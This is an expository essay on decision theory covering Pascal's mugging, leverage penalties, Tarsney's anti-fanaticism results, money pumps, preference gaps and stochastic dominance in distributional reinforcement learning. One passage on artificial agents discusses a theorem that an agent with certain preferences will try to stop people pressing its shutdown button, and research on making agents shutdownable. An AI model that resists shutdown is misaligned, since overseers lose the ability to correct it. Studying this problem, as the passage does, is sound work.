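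In practice, nobody can work out a program's minimum probability from its code. Running the program for longer may reveal more people whom the agent could affect, and each discovery lowers the probability.

### The muggle

The penalty also makes it harder for the agent to learn that it has a lot of influence. One bit of evidence doubles the odds in favor of a hypothesis, so a penalty of 1/N takes log₂ N extra bits to overcome. The table shows how much evidence it would take to reach even odds on a story whose probability is 10⁻²⁰ before the penalty. The last column assumes independent observations, each ten times as likely if the story is true as if it is false.

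| People the agent could affect | Bits needed without the penalty | Bits needed with it | Observations needed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 66 | 100 | 30 |
| 10³⁰ | 66 | 166 | 50 |
| 10⁸⁰ | 66 | 332 | 100 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 66 | 399 | 120 |
| A googolplex | 66 | about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ | about 10¹⁰⁰ |

Overcoming a penalty of 10¹⁰⁰ takes only 332 bits of evidence. A person who flips a coin 332 times and writes down the results ends up believing in a sequence that had about a 1-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of occurring. But overcoming a penalty of a googolplex, or 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰, would take about 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits, which is more than any brain could take in. Yudkowsky puts the limit for a human lifetime at a likelihood ratio of 10 to the power 10²⁶, or about 3 × 10²⁶ bits. This is generous, since a megabit per second for a century is only about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits.

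Real agents reach a limit much sooner, because a single fault can affect all their observations. Suppose there is a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance that the agent's senses have failed in a way that would produce everything it has seen. Its evidence can then never favor the story by more than 10⁴⁰ to 1, however long it watches. Evidence that strong would convince the agent if there were no penalty. With the penalty and 10³⁰ lives at stake, the story's probability starts at 10⁻⁵⁰ and never rises above about 10⁻¹⁰.

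Yudkowsky calls an agent in this position Pascal's muggle, after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books. In his example, the mugger promises to save a googolplex lives and then tears open the sky. The muggle accepts that the mugger may have strange powers, but remains certain that he won't save a googolplex people.

A few days later, the muggle is at work in a physics institute when a colleague brings in some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. The equations also imply that humanity's descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people. That would give everyone alive today enormous influence, so the muggle concludes that the equations must be wrong.

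This second case is more damaging because nobody is trying to cheat the agent. The prior leads the agent to reject a well-confirmed theory only because of what the theory would allow people to do.

### Paying without believing

Part of the answer is that the penalty does little harm at more ordinary scales. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that its future depends on the 10¹¹ or so humans who have lived on Earth. The prior probability of being one of those humans is then around 10⁻⁶⁸, and overcoming it takes about 226 bits of evidence. Looking around a room provides enough evidence if hardly anyone except early humans has experiences like that. Believing that one is also among 10⁴ people with a decisive role in saving that future takes only about 23 more bits.

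Gwern objects that the penalty would make people start out absurdly pessimistic about global warming, because its effects could reach trillions of future people. But an agent needs only 40 bits of evidence to offset a penalty of one in a trillion, and ordinary evidence about who it is and when it exists should provide that.

The muggle could also accept the equations and doubt that it is an early human, since the penalty applies to holding a position of influence. Perhaps most people with its experiences live in simulations of the past, and their choices have no effect on the future. The muggle could then keep the physics, but it would have to give up its ordinary beliefs about where it is.

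Yudkowsky points out that an agent can respond to evidence without being convinced. Suppose that morning it would have given the torn sky less than a one-in-a-billion chance. Seeing it multiplies the probability of the mugger's claim by at least a billion, from 1/N to 10⁹/N, so paying is now worth at least a billion lives. The agent hands over the five dollars while maintaining that the mugger is almost certainly lying. This example leaves out the complexity penalty. If p is 10⁻²⁰, the same evidence raises the value of paying to only 10⁻¹¹ lives, and the agent still refuses.

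Yudkowsky feels uneasy about an agent that pays for something it thinks has a 10⁹/N chance of happening, and a side bet shows why. The mugger, with the sky still open, could add that a certain unknown horse will win tomorrow's race if he is telling the truth. Most people would then put a few dollars on the horse at long enough odds. The penalized agent won't, because the tip depends on a story that it considers practically impossible and takes seriously only when the stakes are astronomical.

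Yudkowsky prefers to reconsider the prior. If someone assigned a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to something and then sees strong evidence for it, they should suspect that they miscalculated the prior, and not just multiply it by the strength of the evidence. On this view, the agent refuses the mugger at first but changes its mind when it sees strong evidence, such as the sky opening.

The trouble is that the agent can predict this change of mind. Suppose it gives the display a probability of 10⁻¹², and knows that after seeing it, it would give the mugger a 1-in-1,000 chance of being honest. Then its present probability that he is honest must be at least

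10⁻¹² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹⁵

At 10³⁰ lives, this makes paying worth at least 10¹⁵ lives before anything has happened to the sky.

Yudkowsky accepts that refusing to pay is incoherent here, but excuses it because real minds have limited computing power. Someone can reasonably give a theorem a 50% chance of being true, then raise that to 90% after hearing of a lemma that makes it obvious. But that person changes their mind as soon as someone mentions the lemma, whereas Yudkowsky wants the torn sky to count only if it actually appears. An agent that has already worked out how it would react can't use limited computing power as an excuse. It can either keep the penalty and remain a muggle, or give up the penalty and pay at once.

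### Which people could the agent have been?

The penalty treats the agent as a random draw from everyone who exists. Philosophers call this the self-sampling assumption, and it has a well-known rival. Suppose a coin toss determines how many people there will be. On tails there is one person, who holds a fake button. On heads there are ten people, one of whom holds a real button that looks the same, and the other nine have no button. Someone wakes up holding a button.

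Under self-sampling, heads and the real button have a joint probability of ½ × 1/10, and tails and the fake one have a probability of ½. The chance that the button is real is 1/11. The self-indication assumption tells the agent to give more weight to worlds with more people in them, in proportion to their number. The factor of ten in favor of heads cancels the 1/10, and the chance rises to ½. It would stay at ½ with 10³⁰ people, so there is no penalty at all. (Self-indication has a strange consequence of its own, since it makes an agent favor enormous populations before it has looked at anything.)

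The penalty is also hard to justify if an agent chooses one policy for all its copies. Suppose there are 10³⁰ copies, and a powerful being will approach exactly one of them and kill the rest unless that copy pays. If the story is true, one copy is certain to be approached, so a policy of paying saves 10³⁰ lives. The agent has no reason to divide that benefit by 10³⁰ to reflect the chance that any particular copy is the one approached.

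The agent should also consider equally large worlds that contain only liars. If liars approach one copy in a million, a policy of paying costs 10²⁴ copies five dollars each, equivalent to 1.35 × 10²¹ lives. If the honest being's world is only 10⁻²⁰ times as probable as the liars' world, the lives saved by paying, weighted by that ratio, come to only 10¹⁰, so the agent should refuse.

But there might be 10⁶⁰ copies, of whom 10³⁰ meet honest beings that each control 10³⁰ others. If this is a tenth as probable as the first honest world, paying is worth 10³⁹ lives and the verdict reverses. Including a possible world of 10⁶⁰ copies with liars reverses it again. Larger worlds keep reversing the verdict, so the sum never converges. An agent that reasons this way still has the problem that the penalty was supposed to solve.

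### Bystanders, paperclips and later generations

Suppose twenty bystanders overhear the mugger. If the penalty applies only to the person with the five dollars, the bystanders can believe the story much more than that person does on the same evidence, so they should beg the person to pay. But a bystander who prepared to pay instead would gain the same influence, so the penalty would apply and that bystander would believe the story much less.

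A better interpretation is that the penalty applies to being anywhere near such a rare event. If a lottery has 10³⁰ players and one winner, and pranksters dressed as lottery officials visit one player in a million, there are 10²⁴ pranksters for every real official. A player visited by an apparent official should be very doubtful that the official is real, and so should a neighbor watching from across the street. If there were only nine pranksters, both should think there is a one-in-ten chance that the official is real.

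The penalty is harder to justify for a machine that values paperclips. If the mugger offers it 10³⁰ paperclips, the machine can't reason as if it were a random member of a group of 10³⁰ observers, because paperclips don't observe anything. Yudkowsky suggests replacing people with causal nodes, the points in a network of causes and effects. A random node has at most about a 100/N chance of being in a unique position to affect N others, which restores the penalty. But the machine already knows that it is a mind, so it is unclear why it should reason as if it might have been a paperclip.

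Bostrom's mugger promises Pascal happy days instead of lives. The penalty can handle this if the agent counts moments of experience, because very few moments in such a long life would come before the bargain. It can't handle a promise to make one moment 10³⁰ times as good, because the promise affects only one moment and the penalty doesn't grow with the value the mugger claims for it.

The original counting argument also needs a strict definition of influence. Suppose humanity will last for N generations, any of which could end it. The first generation controls the fate of N − 1 others, the next controls the fate of N − 2, and the average is close to N/2. Great influence is then common, and a penalty of 1/N would be badly wrong. Yudkowsky's counting excludes this case by assuming that at most ten events settle anyone's fate. But a person in the last generation exists only if every earlier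 generation refrains from ending humanity, and an agent might face a threat to destroy the future.

Gwern raises the possibility of an infinite population. If infinitely many people are divided into groups of N and each person is put in charge of a different group, everyone controls N fates, although only one person controls each fate. The counting argument fails because there is no finite total to divide. Yudkowsky replies that if problems arise only with infinity, the problem may lie with infinity itself. This reply assumes a finite population, which is a strong assumption because nobody knows the size of the universe.

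### Penalties without observers

An agent could also assign lower probabilities to larger promises without reasoning as if it were a randomly chosen person. Gwern compares three ways of doing this. The mugger can always name a large enough reward if the probability falls more slowly than the reward rises, but not if it falls in proportion to the reward or faster.

Gwern prefers the proportional rule because of a test in which the mugger splits his offer. He asks for a penny 2,000 times, promising 1/2,000 of the reward each time, instead of asking for $20 once. According to Gwern, an agent whose probability falls faster than in proportion to the promised reward may accept the small offers and reject the large one, while an agent using the proportional rule treats them alike.

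The arithmetic doesn't support this. Under the proportional rule every offer has the same expected value, whatever its size. Say it is $1.

| How the probability falls | Expected value of the $20 offer | Expected value of each penny offer | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | $1 | $0.0005 | Rejects both |
| In proportion to the reward | $1 | $1 | Rejects the $20 offer, accepts all the penny offers |
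| With the square of the reward | $1 | $2,000 | Rejects the $20 offer, accepts all the penny offers |

Only an agent that ignores the size of the promise passes the test, and that is the agent the mugger can exploit. Yudkowsky's haggler, who buys one expected life for a penny, exploits the same flaw. The best remedy is to judge the 2,000 offers together, since they all depend on whether the same man has the same powers. Agents that ignore small probabilities need this remedy too.

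Ordinary probability theory penalizes large populations only on the whole. The probabilities of all possible population sizes can't add up to more than 1, so they must generally shrink quickly as the sizes grow, but individual numbers can be exceptions. A mugger can choose one of these exceptions, such as 3^^^3, which a short program can produce.

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky considered a penalty on hypotheses that need a lot of time or memory to compute. This would make a world with 3^^^^3 people extremely improbable. It would also count against quantum physics, which takes far more computation than a rough simulation of one human mind, and against real galaxies rather than lights on a painted backdrop. The leverage penalty does better here because it lets the universe be as large as the evidence suggests.

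### Should the stakes affect what the agent believes?

Many people think that beliefs should follow the evidence, and that changing them because a calculation gives an unwelcome answer is wishful thinking. They would say that if an agent's utilities lead it to act foolishly, the designer should change the utilities.

Hanson's version has a good answer to this. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that aliens will arrive next year and make a randomly chosen human the ruler of the Earth. If eight billion people are alive, each should divide that chance by eight billion to get their own chance of becoming ruler. The division doesn't depend on how much they would enjoy ruling. An agent with bounded utility, or one that cared about nobody, would have to do the same.

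Yudkowsky's other reason for the penalty is that expected utilities don't converge without it, and here the charge of wishful thinking is justified. Convergence is the main reason for adopting the penalty in the paperclip machine case, because the argument from random selection is so weak there.

The blog post *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal's Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* calls the leverage penalty "a crude hack" and bases the refusal on the agent's policy instead. An agent known to pay for wild promises will attract more of them, just as muggers carry guns because people give money to muggers who have guns, and would carry bananas if that worked too. The post therefore recommends refusing the stranger in the alley but paying him once he makes the sky open, because someone who can do that has easier ways to get five dollars.

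This matches what most people would probably do, and it doesn't rely on tiny probabilities. But a commenter on *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky)* objects that, without a leverage penalty, the small chance that the mugger is honest vastly outweighs these practical concerns. The opening example supports this objection, since paying there is worth ten billion lives, while losing five dollars to each of a million liars is equivalent to losing 1,350. The policy argument can justify refusing only if something else already limits the weight of the mugger's promise.

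## Can a rule refuse every long shot without circular preferences?

The mugger's offer is unusual because without him the agent has practically no chance of saving 10³⁰ lives. In most real decisions with enormous stakes, the prize is already fairly likely and the agent can only make it slightly more likely. Under several rules, an agent that refuses the mugger will still give up a great deal for such a small increase in probability. An agent whose rule never allows this sacrifice has circular preferences.

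### Small probabilities and small changes

In the voting example, the voter's candidate already has an even chance of winning. Voting raises that chance very slightly, while an hour of television would improve the voter's evening whoever wins. Spending to prevent human extinction is similar. Humanity already has some chance of surviving, and the money would raise it by a tiny amount but could instead help poor people whether or not humanity survives.

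In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) compares choices like these with simpler ones like the mugging. In both columns of this table, the long shot is worth ten billion lives in expectation.

| | Small probability | Small change |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 10³⁰ lives at the start | 0 | 50% |
| Safe bet | 1,000 lives saved for certain | 1,000 lives saved for certain |
| Long shot | Raises the chance to 10⁻²⁰ | Raises the chance to 50% + 10⁻²⁰ |

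Anyone who finds it absurd to take the long shot in the first column will probably find it absurd in the second. The two are easy to confuse because people often describe a vote as a tiny chance of making a huge difference. Tarsney thinks an agent should care about how things turn out rather than about the difference it makes. On that view, a good result is quite probable whether or not the agent votes, and the vote changes that probability only slightly.

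An opponent of fanaticism who wants to cover both columns needs a stronger thesis, which Tarsney calls General Anti-Fanaticism. It requires that there be some sure gain and some small probability such that the agent always prefers the gain to moving that much probability from one outcome to another. For example, an agent might always prefer giving someone twenty more happy years to raising the chance of any outcome by 10⁻²⁰, however good the outcome is and however likely it already was.

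Bounded utility doesn't meet this requirement. Take the function u(v) = v/(v + c) again, with c at one million lives. Suppose the agent already has a chance q of a prize so large that its utility is practically 1, and otherwise gets nothing. If the prize arrives, saving s lives as well adds almost nothing, because utility is already near its limit. If it doesn't arrive, which has probability 1 − q, saving them adds s/(s + c). Raising the chance of the prize by ε adds about ε, so the agent prefers the increase when

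ε > (1 − q) × s/(s + c)

The table applies this to a sure gain of 1,000 lives.

| Existing chance of the prize | Increase that outweighs saving 1,000 lives |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 99.9999% | 1 in a billion |

The threshold above which an increase in probability matters falls toward zero as the prize becomes more certain, so any increase, however small, matters in some cases. An agent that thinks humanity has a 99.9999% chance of a vast future would let 1,000 people die to raise that chance by two billionths.

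Tail discounting doesn't meet the requirement either, because it counts an increase from 50% in full.

### Three trades that lead back to the start

No cleverer procedure can fix this without giving something up. Tarsney proved that General Anti-Fanaticism is incompatible with three principles that are hard to deny:

- No best outcome: for every outcome, there is a better one.
- Minimal dominance: if one outcome is better than another, the agent prefers getting the better one for certain to getting the worse one for certain.
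- Acyclicity: the agent's strict preferences never form a circle.

Acyclicity is weaker than transitivity because it doesn't restrict how indifference or preference gaps combine. A matching theorem for losses assumes there is no worst outcome.

Three equally likely states are enough to show the problem. Suppose the agent always prefers a sure gain of 1 to any shift in probability of up to one third. This threshold is absurdly high, but a lower one would need a longer table.

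| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| After the first trade | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| After the second trade | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| After the third trade | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each trade adds 1 in every state and takes away 3 in one of them. In the first trade, the agent can either gain 1 for certain or keep an extra 3 in state 1. State 1 has a probability of only one third, so the agent takes the sure gain and regards the trade as an improvement. It makes the other two trades for the same reason. Every state has then gained 1 three times and lost 3 once, so the agent is back where it started after three trades that it regarded as improvements.

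A lower threshold makes the circle of preferences longer but doesn't remove it. If the agent ignores shifts in probability of up to one in a million, a dealer can use a million equally likely states and reduce the payoff in one of them by a million at each trade. The assumption that there is no best outcome guarantees that the agent can always gain a little more, and minimal dominance guarantees that it prefers to do so.

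In this example, the numbers 2, 1 and 0 only change places, so every row gives the same probability distribution. One objection is that an agent that looks only at distributions would be indifferent between the rows. Tarsney's proof avoids this objection by using prospects with at most two different values. With three states, one such sequence is (3, 3, 3), (1, 4, 4), (2, 2, 5) and then (3, 3, 3) again. These distributions differ, and each trade still adds 1 in every state and takes 3 from one state.

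The argument resembles one that the philosopher Derek Parfit made about helping people. Suppose that giving one person an extra year of life is always better than giving any number of people an extra minute each. In a population of a million, someone could face this choice a million times, with a different person who could get the year each time. Always choosing the year would give everyone one more year, while always choosing the minute would give everyone almost two. Someone who favors large benefits for one person over small benefits for many can pick a different example and deny that small benefits of that kind ever add up to a large one. An opponent of fanaticism can't reply this way, because enough small shifts in probability always add up to certainty.

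A few people have rejected the premise that there is no best outcome. Leibniz held that our world is the best possible one, and someone who thinks that only suffering matters might consider an empty world unbeatable. One can also keep the premise and reject minimal dominance by giving the utility function a maximum that outcomes actually reach. For example, every world at least as good as one with a trillion long, happy lives might have the same utility. Some sure gain is then large enough to raise every outcome to the maximum, and no long shot can beat that. This avoids circular preferences, but the agent won't give up anything to save a life in a world that already has maximum utility. Tarsney doesn't find this view at all plausible.

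### Quantile discounting

An agent that keeps the other two premises and satisfies General Anti-Fanaticism has to accept circular preferences. Tarsney describes what he considers the most natural rule of this kind, called quantile discounting. It works as follows:

1. For each option, line up the possible outcomes from worst to best, giving each a share of the line equal to its probability. The outcome halfway along is the median, and the outcome three quarters of the way along is the 75th percentile.
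2. Compare the two options at every point on the line.
3. If option B is better over no more than a small share t of the line, and option A is better over at least some other fixed share, choose A. It doesn't matter how much better B is where it leads.

Suppose the agent has an even chance of 10³⁰ lives, and can either save 1,000 people or raise that chance by 10⁻²⁰. Saving the 1,000 gives a slightly better outcome almost everywhere on the line. Raising the chance gives a vastly better outcome, but only over a stretch 10⁻²⁰ wide near the middle, so the agent saves the 1,000. Quantile discounting succeeds where tail discounting fails because a different starting chance would move that stretch along the line without widening it.

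The same feature makes the agent's preferences circular. Suppose t is slightly more than one third and the agent accepts any trade that improves the other two thirds of the line.

| Trade | Worst third | Middle third | Best third |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 3) for (1, 4, 4) | Worse | Better | Better |
| (1, 4, 4) for (2, 2, 5) | Better | Worse | Better |
| (2, 2, 5) for (3, 3, 3) | Better | Better | Worse |

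The agent makes all three trades. If the dealer takes 0.1 from every outcome in the last trade, the agent still accepts and ends up with 2.9 for certain, when it could have kept 3.

### Are the circles too long to matter?

A defender of quantile discounting can answer that nobody would set the threshold at one third. Tarsney points out that an agent with a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵ may have no circle of preferences shorter than 10¹⁵ steps. At one trade per second, a dealer would need about 32 million years to complete a circle of that length.

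This makes exploitation unlikely, but still possible in principle. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* describes a kind of pump in which an agent that looks ahead pays at the first step to avoid later trades, as the professor paid the dean. With a circle of 10¹⁵ steps, the agent would pay only if it believed that an extraordinarily long series of offers was coming. An ideal agent might give that some credence, but a real one has little reason to.

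In practice, a threshold this small hardly restrains the agent. On Tarsney's cautious estimate, a donor who spends $3,500 on biosecurity lowers the risk of extinction by 1.4 × 10⁻¹³, which is above a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵, so the agent can't ignore it. Raising the threshold to 10⁻¹² lets the agent ignore it but allows preference cycles of about 10¹² steps, which a machine making a million trades per second could complete in 12 days. At Buffon's suggested threshold of 1 in 10,000, a cycle takes only about 10,000 trades.

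### Constrained permissivism

Tarsney concludes that both extremes are irrational because a fully fanatical agent is vulnerable to the St. Petersburg money pump and a fully anti-fanatical agent has circular preferences. Under an intermediate view called Constrained Permissivism, an agent may have a bounded utility function or preference gaps between some safe bets and long shots.

On this view, to prefer A to B is to intend not to choose B in any final choice where A is available. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A therefore intends to choose none of them when all three are available. Circular preferences are then a problem even without a dealer to exploit them, because the agent can't carry out its intentions if it must choose one of the three.

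Preference gaps seem to create a money pump of their own. Suppose a student has such a gap between medicine and music, and a ten-dollar difference in salary doesn't close it.

1. The student can accept a job in medicine at the full salary or decline it.
2. A student who declines can choose between a job in music and a job in medicine that pays ten dollars less.

The student's preferences allow declining the first job, since music might follow, and also allow taking the lower-paid medical job over music. A student who does both ends up in medicine for ten dollars less than the first job would have paid.

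The first rule of Constrained Permissivism, Avoidance of Dominated Actions, prevents this. It applies when every plan that reaches a certain choice and takes a certain action there is stochastically dominated by some plan available at the start. The agent must then intend either to avoid that choice or not to take that action. Here, only one plan leads to the lower-paid medical job, and accepting the first offer dominates it. The student may still decline the first offer, but only while intending to go into music if the second choice arises. Before the first choice, the student needs no preference between medicine at the full salary and music.

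The rule can work because these preferences permit the loss but don't require it. In the money pumps against circular preferences, the agent's preferences require each losing step, so the agent can't refuse one without acting against them.

Under a similar policy in Tarsney's earlier paper, an agent can behave like an anti-fanatic without having circular preferences. Once it picks one option over another, it treats the first as at least as good from then on. Suppose it starts with (3, 3, 3), trades it for (1, 4, 4), and trades that for (2, 2, 5). The dealer now offers 2.9 for certain. The agent refuses because its earlier choices commit it to treating (2, 2, 5) as at least as good as (3, 3, 3), which is better than 2.9 for certain. It has taken the sure gain twice and the small shift once. With a million states, it could take the sure gain 999,999 times before it had to stop.

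The pump against fanatics requires another rule. In that pump, the agent can take Blue, or it can take Blue Plus and later swap its prize for a game of Green. Avoidance of Dominated Actions forbids taking Blue, because Blue Plus without a swap is always better. But it doesn't forbid any single swap, since a plan that swaps only one of the possible prizes may be good. The agent goes wrong by intending to swap every prize. The second rule, Avoidance of Dominated Strategies, therefore applies to the agent's intentions as a whole and forbids any set of them that is bound to produce a dominated prospect.

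So there is at least one prize that the agent must not intend to swap for Green. Since Green has infinite expected value, the agent can't intend to maximize expected value in every possible case. Suppose the agent expects that, after refusing Green, it will be able to exchange its prize for a game that yields one life fewer than Green at every result. If it plans to refuse Green, it must also intend to refuse that exchange, because it could have had Green instead.

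A resolute fanatic can escape the same money pump only by overriding its preference for Green. An agent with a preference gap has no such preference, so it can keep its prize without acting against its own ranking.

The two rules allow an agent to rank any finite set of prospects exactly as expected value does, for example by using a bounded utility function that is linear over a wide enough range. They don't always allow it to follow General Anti-Fanaticism on a finite set, because for some sets, such as the prospects in the three trades, doing so makes its preferences circular.

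Tarsney conjectures, but does not prove, that the first rule stops every money pump that exploits preference gaps. He admits that the rules protect an agent only while its intentions stay the same, though an agent with complete preferences can also lose money by changing its mind. He also admits that the view has to permit an agent to give up a wonderful future for a one-in-a-googol chance of a better one, which most people would call irrational.

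### The case for complete preferences

If rational preferences must be complete, the middle ground becomes much narrower. Tarsney proved that if an agent's preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy minimal dominance, and the agent believes there is no best outcome, then it must sometimes prefer an arbitrarily small shift in probability to a given sure gain. An agent with bounded utility does this when the prize is already almost certain. The designer of an agent that meets Tarsney's conditions can choose where this happens but can't prevent it.

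*Money-Pump Arguments* claims there is a compelling money pump for completeness, as there is for transitivity and independence. To force a loss on the student, the argument needs an extra principle of caution, roughly that an agent shouldn't enter a situation where it might permissibly end up worse off and can't end up better off. The student can reply that entering the situation is fine as long as they avoid the bad option. *There are no coherence theorems*, a forum post about AI safety, also argues that the pump for completeness relies on an assumption that is probably false.

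Another objection is that the rules only delay completeness, because each choice closes a gap in the agent's preferences. This is partly right, because an agent that has already turned down many offers may have little freedom left. But the gaps close only where earlier choices matter, and two agents that start with the same gaps may close them in opposite ways. If their preferences were complete, each would have settled the question before choosing.

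Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) give a different argument, without money pumps, in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*. It relies mainly on two principles. The first, negative dominance, is that one lottery is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. The second is that a lottery is better if it gives some people stochastically dominant prospects and everyone else equally good ones.

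Twins who could each go into medicine or music illustrate the conflict.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Anna: medicine with a $10 raise. Ben: music | Anna: music. Ben: medicine with a $10 raise |
| Lottery 2 | Both: medicine | Both: music |

In both lotteries, each twin has an even chance of going into medicine or music, but medicine pays $10 more in lottery 1, so lottery 1 is better for each twin. But if medicine and music can't be ranked, no outcome of lottery 1 seems better than any outcome of lottery 2. For example, compared with the outcome of lottery 2 in which both twins become doctors, lottery 1 gives one twin $10 more and the other a career in music instead of medicine. Negative dominance then implies that lottery 1 isn't better.

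This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that some lives or worlds can't be ranked. It doesn't directly threaten Constrained Permissivism, which can assume that every pair of outcomes can be ranked and allow gaps in the ranking only between risky prospects. An agent can rank 10³⁰ lives above one life and still have no preference between one life for certain and a 10⁻²⁰ chance of 10³⁰ lives.

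Views that allow gaps between outcomes have to give up something else. Lederman shows that negative dominance conflicts with independence on these views, and develops a consistent theory that keeps negative dominance and drops independence. Even stochastic dominance becomes controversial. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two boxes holds a contract in medicine and which holds one in music, and someone adds a dollar to the first box. The first box offers better chances, but however the coin lands, its contents are not preferable to those of the second. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that the agent must still prefer the first box. If outcomes can have gaps, the two rules against dominated choices depend on judgments like this.

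### Preference gaps in artificial agents

*There are no coherence theorems* points out that philosophers usually use money pumps to argue that agents ought to satisfy an axiom, while writers on AI safety often use them to predict that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. The prediction needs extra support, because even if preference gaps were irrational, training might not remove them, and some researchers want to build them in deliberately.

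One reason is that they could make a machine easier to shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. Under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. An agent with no preference between longer and shorter histories would lack this motive, and researchers have tried to train such agents in simple grid worlds. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem have imposed a high "safety tax", a loss in the model's performance.

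Gaps in the preferences of the people an AI system learns from can also matter. Developers commonly train language models by requiring a person to pick the better of two answers. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that someone forced to choose between answers they can't rank will look irrational to the system, because they may choose differently the next time. This matters for safety because a system that is confident about what a person wants, and considers that person irrational, has less reason to defer to them.

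These proposals concern gaps between histories or answers, so they aren't evidence that an agent can safely have gaps between safe bets and long shots. An agent that uses gaps that way also needs a record of its intentions, because if it declines one offer and starts the next task without remembering why, it can still take the lower-paid medical job.

Benavoli and colleagues also propose giving shutdown instructions absolute priority, so that disobeying one is infinitely worse than failing at a task. If this priority extends to probabilities, the agent will give up everything else it values to reduce the chance of a single act of disobedience by 10⁻²⁰. A fanatical agent, by contrast, takes a long shot only when the prize is large enough.

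## Can a planner or learning agent choose by stochastic dominance?

A program can choose by stochastic dominance if it learns the whole return distribution of each action, and comparing two such distributions takes little computation. The harder problems are that the number of plans worth keeping can grow very quickly, and that the effect of background uncertainty depends on far tails that a program can't learn from experience.

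### Learning a return distribution

An ordinary learning program estimates one number for each action in each state, the expected return. It updates the estimate with Bellman's equation, which sets the expected return equal to the average immediate reward plus γ times the expected return from the next state. Distributional reinforcement learning applies the same equation to whole distributions. If G(s, a) is the random return from taking action a in state s, then

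G(s, a) has the same distribution as R + γ × G(s′, a′)

where R is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent takes there. Suppose the return from the next state is equally likely to be 0 or 10, the reward is 1 and γ is 0.9. The return from the present state is then equally likely to be 1 or 10. If the action can lead to several states, the program repeats this for each one and mixes the results in proportion to their probabilities.

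The program must also store each distribution as a finite set of numbers. C51, a method that Bellemare, Dabney and Munos introduced in 2017, fixes 51 possible returns and learns a probability for each. When an update produces a return between two of the fixed values, C51 splits the probability between them. On a coarser grid of 0, 5 and 10, for example, a return of 1 becomes an 80% chance of 0 and a 20% chance of 5. Quantile methods instead fix the probabilities and learn the returns. With 16 stored values, or particles, for example, each represents one sixteenth of the distribution.

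According to *Learning to Play* (2026), distributional methods perform well on Atari games. But most of them don't use what they learn about the spread of possible rewards to choose actions. As *ES-C51* (2025) explains, C51 updates its estimates on the assumption that the agent will next take the action with the highest expected reward.

### Comparing two estimates

*A Random Rule Model* (2026) gives a finite test for first-order dominance. The program lists every outcome of either option in order and, for each outcome, calculates each option's probability of doing at least that well. One option dominates if its probability is never lower and is sometimes higher. With equally likely particles, the program can instead sort both sets and compare them pair by pair, from worst to best.

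Second-order dominance, the weaker relation that every risk-averse agent respects, has a similar test. *Stochastically Dominant Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Martin, Lyskawinski and colleagues, 2020) compares running totals of the sorted particles. One option dominates another if its running total is at least as high at every position and higher at one or more.

| Action | Four equally likely returns | Running totals | Expected return |
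|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 4, 9, 15, 22 | 5.5 |
| Uneven | 3, 5, 6, 8 | 3, 8, 14, 22 | 5.5 |
| Bold | 2, 6, 8, 12 | 2, 8, 16, 28 | 7 |

Steady second-order dominates Uneven, but not first-order, because Uneven has the better best return. Neither Steady nor Bold dominates the other in either sense.

The way a program stores its estimates can affect the result. On the grid of 0, 5 and 10, a certain return of 1 is stored as a 20% chance of 5 and an 80% chance of 0. A return that is equally likely to be 0 or 3 is stored as a 30% chance of 5 and a 70% chance of 0, so it appears to dominate, even though its worst case is 0 rather than 1. When all the possible returns lie between two neighboring grid points, a C51-style comparison depends only on expected return.

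Both tests are fast because sorting N particles takes time only slightly more than proportional to N. Searching for the best decision that dominates some benchmark used to take much more computation. *Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints* (Dai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) reports that standard methods based on linear programming need memory proportional to N² and time proportional to N³. The paper's method samples outcomes and adjusts the decision at the levels where the samples violate dominance, so it needs memory proportional to N and time per step nearly proportional to N.

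### Adding the background

A program can apply the background-uncertainty rule as follows:

1. Estimate the return distribution of each action, given the policy the agent will follow afterwards.
2. For each action and each total x, calculate the chance that the return plus the background reaches x. With equally likely particles, this is the average, over the particles, of the chance that the background makes up the difference.
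3. Discard every action that another action dominates once the background is included.
4. Choose among the remaining actions by a second rule, such as the highest average over the worst quarter of returns.

The table shows the result of step 2 for Steady and Bold, with a Laplace background centered on zero.

| Total to reach | Steady, b = 2 | Bold, b = 2 | Steady, b = 10 | Bold, b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
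| 0 | 96.28% | 94.52% | 70.97% | 73.52% |
| 5 | 57.90% | 67.04% | 52.27% | 57.48% |
| 10 | 6.13% | 26.92% | 32.08% | 39.00% |

With b = 2, Steady has the better chance of reaching 0 and Bold has the better chance of reaching 5 or 10, so the program keeps both. The second rule then picks Steady, whose worst quarter averages 4, compared with 2 for Bold. With b = 10, Bold has the better chance of reaching every total, including those not in the table, so the program discards Steady before applying the second rule. Bold starts to dominate Steady when b reaches about 3.56.

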